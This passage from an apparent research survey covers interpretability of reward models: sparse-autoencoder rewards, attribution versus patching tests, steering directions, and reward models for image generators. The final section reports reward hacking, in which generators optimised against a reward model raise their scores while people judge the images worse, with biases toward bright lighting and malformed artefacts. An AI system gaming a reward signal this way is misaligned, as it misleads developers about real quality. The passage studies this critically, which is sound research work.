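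These counts make it plausible that the model learned from ordinary data to penalise web addresses. Running the model on the 199 exceptions would help show how strongly it relies on the rule about web addresses. Riggs agreed that the objection probably did apply to the bonus for "Thank you. No problem!", because, as far as Riggs knew, the assistant in the training data had never said the phrase.

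Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. They removed the later layers and made the predicted reward a weighted sum of the features, $r = \sum_i w_i f_i$. With a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, at most 192 of 65,536 features contribute to any score, so one can list exactly which features went into a score and lower the weight of an unwanted one. The features' names are less certain, because GPT-4o guessed them from passages that activated each feature. The method produces a new reward model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

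### When attribution and intervention disagree

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the parts of a network that appear to supply the reward are also the parts that change it when replaced. The tests used two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. When released, the Skywork model led the RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

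Both models have 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of the final total at the last token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the reward divides exactly into contributions:

$$r = b + w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{64} w\cdot u_k$$

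Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $u_k$ is the output of block $k$, and $w$ holds the weights of the reward output. The term $w\cdot u_k$ is block $k$'s linear attribution.

To measure causal importance, Nadaf ran the model on the better of two answers but replaced one block's output with that block's output for the worse answer. The resulting change in reward is the patching effect. Nadaf then ranked the 64 blocks by the size of each measure and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

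| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in the Skywork model, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but the first two had the largest patching effects (30.3 and 11.5 points). Nadaf's explanation is that other routes through the network can compensate for a late block, but nothing can replace the information lost in an early one.

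Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model elsewhere in the study, but patching took about half an hour per pair, so patching them all would have taken roughly two weeks per model. Three of the six correlations are close to zero and not statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence that attribution failed to predict patching results on these examples than that the two are negatively related in general.

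The two measures also differ by design. Attribution counts only what a block adds directly to the reward at the last token. Patching replaces the block's output at every token, and later blocks respond to the change. Replacing the first MLP's output comes close to replacing the answer itself, so a large effect is unsurprising even without compensation. Even so, a large attribution doesn't mean that changing the block would change the score.

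Nadaf also tried small steps in activation space, the nearest equivalent of changing pixels. For concepts such as agreement and confidence, the library finds a direction $v$ from contrasting answers, adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden activations and records the reward. In the Skywork model, the reward rose linearly with $\alpha$, by about 1.0 point per unit for agreement and 0.7 for hedging. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the network represents these concepts as directions.

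These results may follow from simple arithmetic. For all six concepts, the slope is about 2.9 times the cosine similarity between $v$ and $w$. Adding a vector just before the reward output would produce that pattern and a straight line, whatever the vector meant. A better test would be to rewrite an answer to sound more agreeable and check whether its score rises by a similar amount.

### Reward models for generated images

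A reward model for image generation takes a text prompt and an image and predicts how people would rate the image. Because its input includes pixels, the update rule used on CoinRun frames works without change. The search also has the same risk of following adversarial directions.

Developers more often optimise the generator. They adjust its weights $\phi$ to raise the average score of the images it makes for a prompt $p$:

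$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G_\phi(p)}\bigl[R(p,x)\bigr]$$

The search is restricted to images the generator can produce, so the changes are usually visible. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the usual failure, reward hacking, in which scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. Developers often stop training before the images collapse, which limits the damage but does not remove the cause.

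The images then provide evidence of what the reward model values. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard models give too much weight to bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people. In its example, optimising for the reward model HPSv3 produced an attractive, high-scoring image that did not follow the details of the prompt.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared reward models for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt. Each introduced its own bias, but all of them allowed structural artefacts, where things in the image are malformed. The researchers trained an additional reward model to detect these artefacts.

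Bright lighting and structural artefacts may appear for different reasons. If a reward model's score rises with brightness, training will push the generator towards bright images. An artefact can also spread when it has no effect on the score, because training then does nothing to remove it. The optimised images look the same whether the artefact raises the score or has no effect on it. Repairing the artefact in one image and scoring both versions would show which is true. The score should fall after the repair if the model rewards the artefact, and stay about the same if the artefact has no effect.
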